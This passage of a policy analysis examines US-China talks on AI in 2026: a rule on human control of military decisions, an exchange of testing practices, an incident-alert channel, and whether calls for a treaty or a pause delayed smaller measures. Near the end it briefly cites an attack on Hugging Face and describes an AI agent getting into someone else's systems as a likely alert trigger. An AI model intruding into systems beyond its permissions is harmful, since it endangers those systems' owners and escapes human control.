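| Content | Humans are always involved, and AI does not act autonomously in major military actions | The two countries coordinate to prevent risks and keep AI under human control |
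| Form | An agreement between the presidents | A proposal Xi made to Trump |

The statements Rediff quotes from both sides are compatible, because keeping AI under human control could include keeping people involved in military decisions. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, and there is still no joint text.

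Xi may have accepted the military rule in private but not wanted to bind his armed forces publicly. Or Bessent may have heard a general phrase about human control and reported it as a promise about war. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. If the two leaders include the rule in a written statement in Miami in December, the first explanation will look much more likely.

The rule would also need clearer wording. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which is much narrower. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Recognising a target in a drone image and deciding to destroy it are also separate steps, and armies already use AI for the first.

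A person in the chain of command may not add much control either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defined which decisions humans had to make. He also said the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. Requiring human review would slow each army's decisions, and each would have trouble checking that the other was complying. The Lima statement covers far fewer decisions, but it is easier to understand.

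### Testing practice, shared terms and safety bodies

The United States and China still only expect to exchange testing practices. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in a 10 November speech that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

He was talking about methods, and access to the models themselves looks much less likely. Anthropic lets about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none of them is Chinese, and that Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Each side can explain how it runs a test, but the other usually won't be able to repeat it on the same model.

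The two governments have moved closer to Liu Chong's plan for a common language of risk by agreeing to discuss risks and incidents before limits. But as of mid-November they had not announced a clear threshold for an alert, which is the first term the channel needs.

Contact between the American and Chinese safety bodies started at a disadvantage because China was not among the initial members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, the same month as the Lima statement. The network was meant to share research on AI risks and build common testing practices, which is largely what Bessent now wants to do with Beijing. ABC News's list of results from the September summit does not include a link between CAISI, the American testing centre, and its Chinese counterpart. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutions staff the incident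 channel, which would give the two bodies a practical reason to talk.

### Were the ambitious proposals on the agenda?

The two governments have announced none of the four ambitious proposals: a treaty to limit AI, a compute cap, a pause and a joint laboratory. According to ABC News, the results of the September summit included the AI channel and dialogue, along with items on tariffs, coal, rare earths, fentanyl, Iran and communication between the two militaries. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow development.

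Negotiators seem unlikely to have spent much time on a pause, since their governments had already ruled it out or shown no interest. Officials may still have discussed a slowdown in private.

The timing also suggests that ambitious proposals did not delay the channel, though with so few episodes the evidence is modest. Bessent proposed the alert system six days after Trump had attacked efforts to slow AI as a conspiracy, when the public argument about slowing down was at its height. Beijing confirmed its agreement within six more days. The longest gap in official cooperation came between Lima and the Beijing summit, and the plans campaigners published in those months were not part of any official talks.

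Trump's own call for guardrails may be more likely to crowd out smaller measures in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reports that he told NBC the two countries should have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". If the Treasury's small team now has to turn that remark into a text, it will have less time to define an incident. But the team could save effort by making incident reporting the first guardrail.

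### Other causes of delay

A mismatch between the delegations probably did the most damage to the Geneva talks. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that it would happen again because of a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the party's most senior leaders, to the new talks. Bessent and vice-premier He Lifeng led the new talks instead. They are well matched in rank and both know the trade agenda, but they still need specialists who understand AI.

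The change of US administration is a simpler explanation for the gap after Lima. Trump's team had no reason to defend Biden's dialogue and took more than a year to start its own. Mythos then gave both governments a more immediate reason to talk.

Export controls could plausibly have caused trouble in November 2026. The Commerce Department filed its new chip rules eleven days before the reported date of the AI session, and He and Bessent had to deal with the dispute. But Beijing did not threaten the dialogue over the rules, and Washington had kept chip controls out of its proposal for the channel. The dispute therefore more likely used up the negotiators' time than made Beijing refuse to talk.

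Taiwan seems less important here than it was for the nuclear talks that Beijing suspended in July 2024. It came up again in Shenzhen, but according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, the Chinese account quoted Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. So Beijing would have had little reason to punish him by dropping the AI talks a week later.

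The best explanation for the unfinished channel is that responsibility for it is split among agencies in both countries. The two leaders could easily approve a line of communication, but testing experts, company regulators and security officials have to decide what goes through it. These officials work for different agencies, and the trade negotiators in charge have no authority over some of them. This problem would remain even if campaigners stopped asking for a treaty.

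If another subject did crowd out AI in November, trade is the most likely, because the same two officials lead both sets of talks and only the trade truce has a public deadline.

### Funding, expert talks and hearings

The ambitious proposals could still have displaced smaller measures outside government. A foundation that pays for a treaty campaign can't spend the same money on work on testing methods, and a scientist who drafts red lines has less time to define what counts as an incident.

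The examples so far give mixed evidence on whether ambitious proposals draw resources away from smaller measures. Guerreschi's coalition has far too small a budget to take much from practical safety work. MIRI spends staff time on its treaty draft but also works on smaller steps. Yoshua Bengio has supported both kinds of work, helping write the study that looked for safety research the US and China could share and signing FLI's call for a pause.

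Expert dialogues may face a more direct choice, since a meeting of a few days can cover only so many subjects. But some of the verification work that the IDAIS scientists asked for in Venice would be useful even without red lines. A better test would be whether the experts dropped practical subjects to make room for a ban, but their final statements alone can't show that.

In Congress, the bills to ban superintelligence (in the research sense) compete for attention with Representative Trahan's milder proposals on incident reporting and audits. Both could still pass in the new Congress, but the chip bills have a much better chance and have taken up far more of this autumn's legislative effort on China.

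These examples can't settle whether ambitious proposals crowded out smaller measures. Grant totals by purpose would show whether money moved from practical safety work to treaty campaigns after 2023. Meeting agendas and committee calendars could show whether experts and legislators shifted their attention in the same way. Until someone makes these comparisons, crowding out remains unproven, though it is more plausible outside government than in the official talks.

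### Did alarm about a slowdown help?

The opposite claim is that calls to slow AI made the channel easier to accept. By mid-September, warnings from people inside the laboratories had helped put AI at the top of the summit agenda. Trump and Xi didn't want to slow AI, but they could hardly ignore the subject. A channel let them respond to the warnings with almost no harm to their AI industries.

This is plausible, but the two governments had other reasons to want a warning line. They had agreed to a dialogue in May, two months before the employees' letter and four months before Amodei's essay. The attack on Hugging Face then showed why a warning line might be useful even if nobody was calling for a slowdown. The attack closely resembles what Triolo describes as a likely trigger for an alert, an agent getting into someone else's systems.

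The incidents also caused many of the calls for a slowdown, so nobody can fully separate their effects. An official's memoir or internal record might show that the White House offered the channel as an alternative to a pause. Without such evidence, the incidents are the more convincing explanation, though the calls probably added some urgency.
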